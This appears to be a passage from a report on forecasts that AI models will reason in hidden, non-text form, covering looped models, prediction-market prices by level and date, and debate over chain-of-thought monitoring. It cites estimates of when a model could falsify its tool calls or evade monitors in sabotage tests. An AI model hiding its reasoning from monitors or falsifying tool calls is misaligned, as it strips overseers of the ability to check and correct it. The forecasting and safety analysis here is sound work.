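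Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, thought that continuing to develop the technique would probably produce models that can reason privately for an indefinite time. *How concerned should we be* is less sure, since the largest published looped models use few loops. But if hundreds of loops prove practical, it considers a looped model with 10,000 hidden serial operations much more likely than an ordinary model of that depth, because a developer could add most of the loops after training.

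The same essay puts the danger at roughly that depth. Its author doubts that a model with twice GPT-4's depth could work out a robust way to falsify its tool calls, but thinks one with 10 or 20 times the depth might. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, that would mean 5,000 to 10,000 heavy operations per token, just below or at the stricter limit for level 2. The essay also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests, but warns that repeated layers may have quite a different effect from new ones.

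Forecasters also disagree about whether developers will soon have a substitute for readable text. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September 2026 that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activity would be at least as good as CoT monitors. Greenblatt doubted that strong interpretability methods would be working by then, and added that such monitors might outperform CoT monitors only because the CoT had lost nearly all its value. If roon is right, one of the main reasons to avoid level 2 could weaken before the end of 2027.

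### The forecasts by level and date

The table sets the dated forecasts beside the three levels. A price for 1 January 2028 covers everything up to the end of 2027.

| Level | By 1 January 2027 | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: bounded looping | 39% (latent space market, April 2026) | 57% (same market) |
| 2: long opaque recurrence | 38% (neuralese market, December 2025); about 35% (public release question, August 2025) | 54% (neuralese market); 61% in August 2025 and just over 50% in November (public release question) |
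| 3: replacement of the CoT | None | No probability; Lunt predicts that text will remain |

The level 1 figures now matter mainly as a record of what people expected. If *The Information* was right, a frontier developer reached that level in September 2026. No prediction market covers how many others will follow. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, expected other companies to find the technique soon and thought they might put efficiency ahead of monitorability, but he gave no date.

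Level 2 has the only forecasts that are still of use, and they need adjusting because 2026 is almost over. If no model qualifies before January, the chance that traders gave to 2027 alone is:

chance in 2027 = (P₂₀₂₈ − P₂₀₂₇) / (1 − P₂₀₂₇)

Here P₂₀₂₇ and P₂₀₂₈ are the probabilities for 1 January of each year. The neuralese market's December 2025 prices give (0.54 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 26%. Its October prices give 33%, and the August 2025 distribution on Metaculus gives about 40%. These results assume that a year without neuralese would not have changed forecasters' estimates for the next. In practice it might have lowered them, while Astra's loops might have raised them. The neuralese market's rules are wider, which is a reason to give a deployed level 2 model a lower probability.

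There is no usable forecast for level 3. The prediction market on neuralese by 2030 runs past 2027 and would also resolve yes for an ordinary model with an unreadable chain of thought. A forecast for level 2 can serve as a rough upper bound on the probability of level 3, since level 3 would normally imply level 2.

The market prices don't show the reasons behind them, but the written forecasts do give arguments. *AI 2027* argues that latent reasoning becomes more worthwhile as techniques improve and post-training increases. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* weighs the possible gains against the shortage of suitable training data, the inefficiency of sequential training and the value of readable reasoning. Its author remained undecided, but was slightly more confident than Roger's market that AI would keep reasoning in text. The essay also cites a market that gave 91% to transformers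 remaining the best language models by 2026, but that is little evidence about latent reasoning, because looped transformers also count as transformers.

A commenter on the essay argued that restraint would matter little if neuralese made models meaningfully better, because all AI companies would adopt it as soon as they had reduced the immediate behavioural problems to the usual level. The essay's author agreed, but thought it was still worth asking whether and when such a gain would appear.

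Another commenter on *How concerned should we be* proposed a different route, continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its work. Even a modest version might store what the model learns as vectors and update them as it reads, so hidden computation could build up over a long task. This resembles the memory in *AI 2027*, and it could bring a model to level 2 even if its developer did not want to replace the CoT. It would probably count under the neuralese market's rules. Neither commenter gave a probability or a date.
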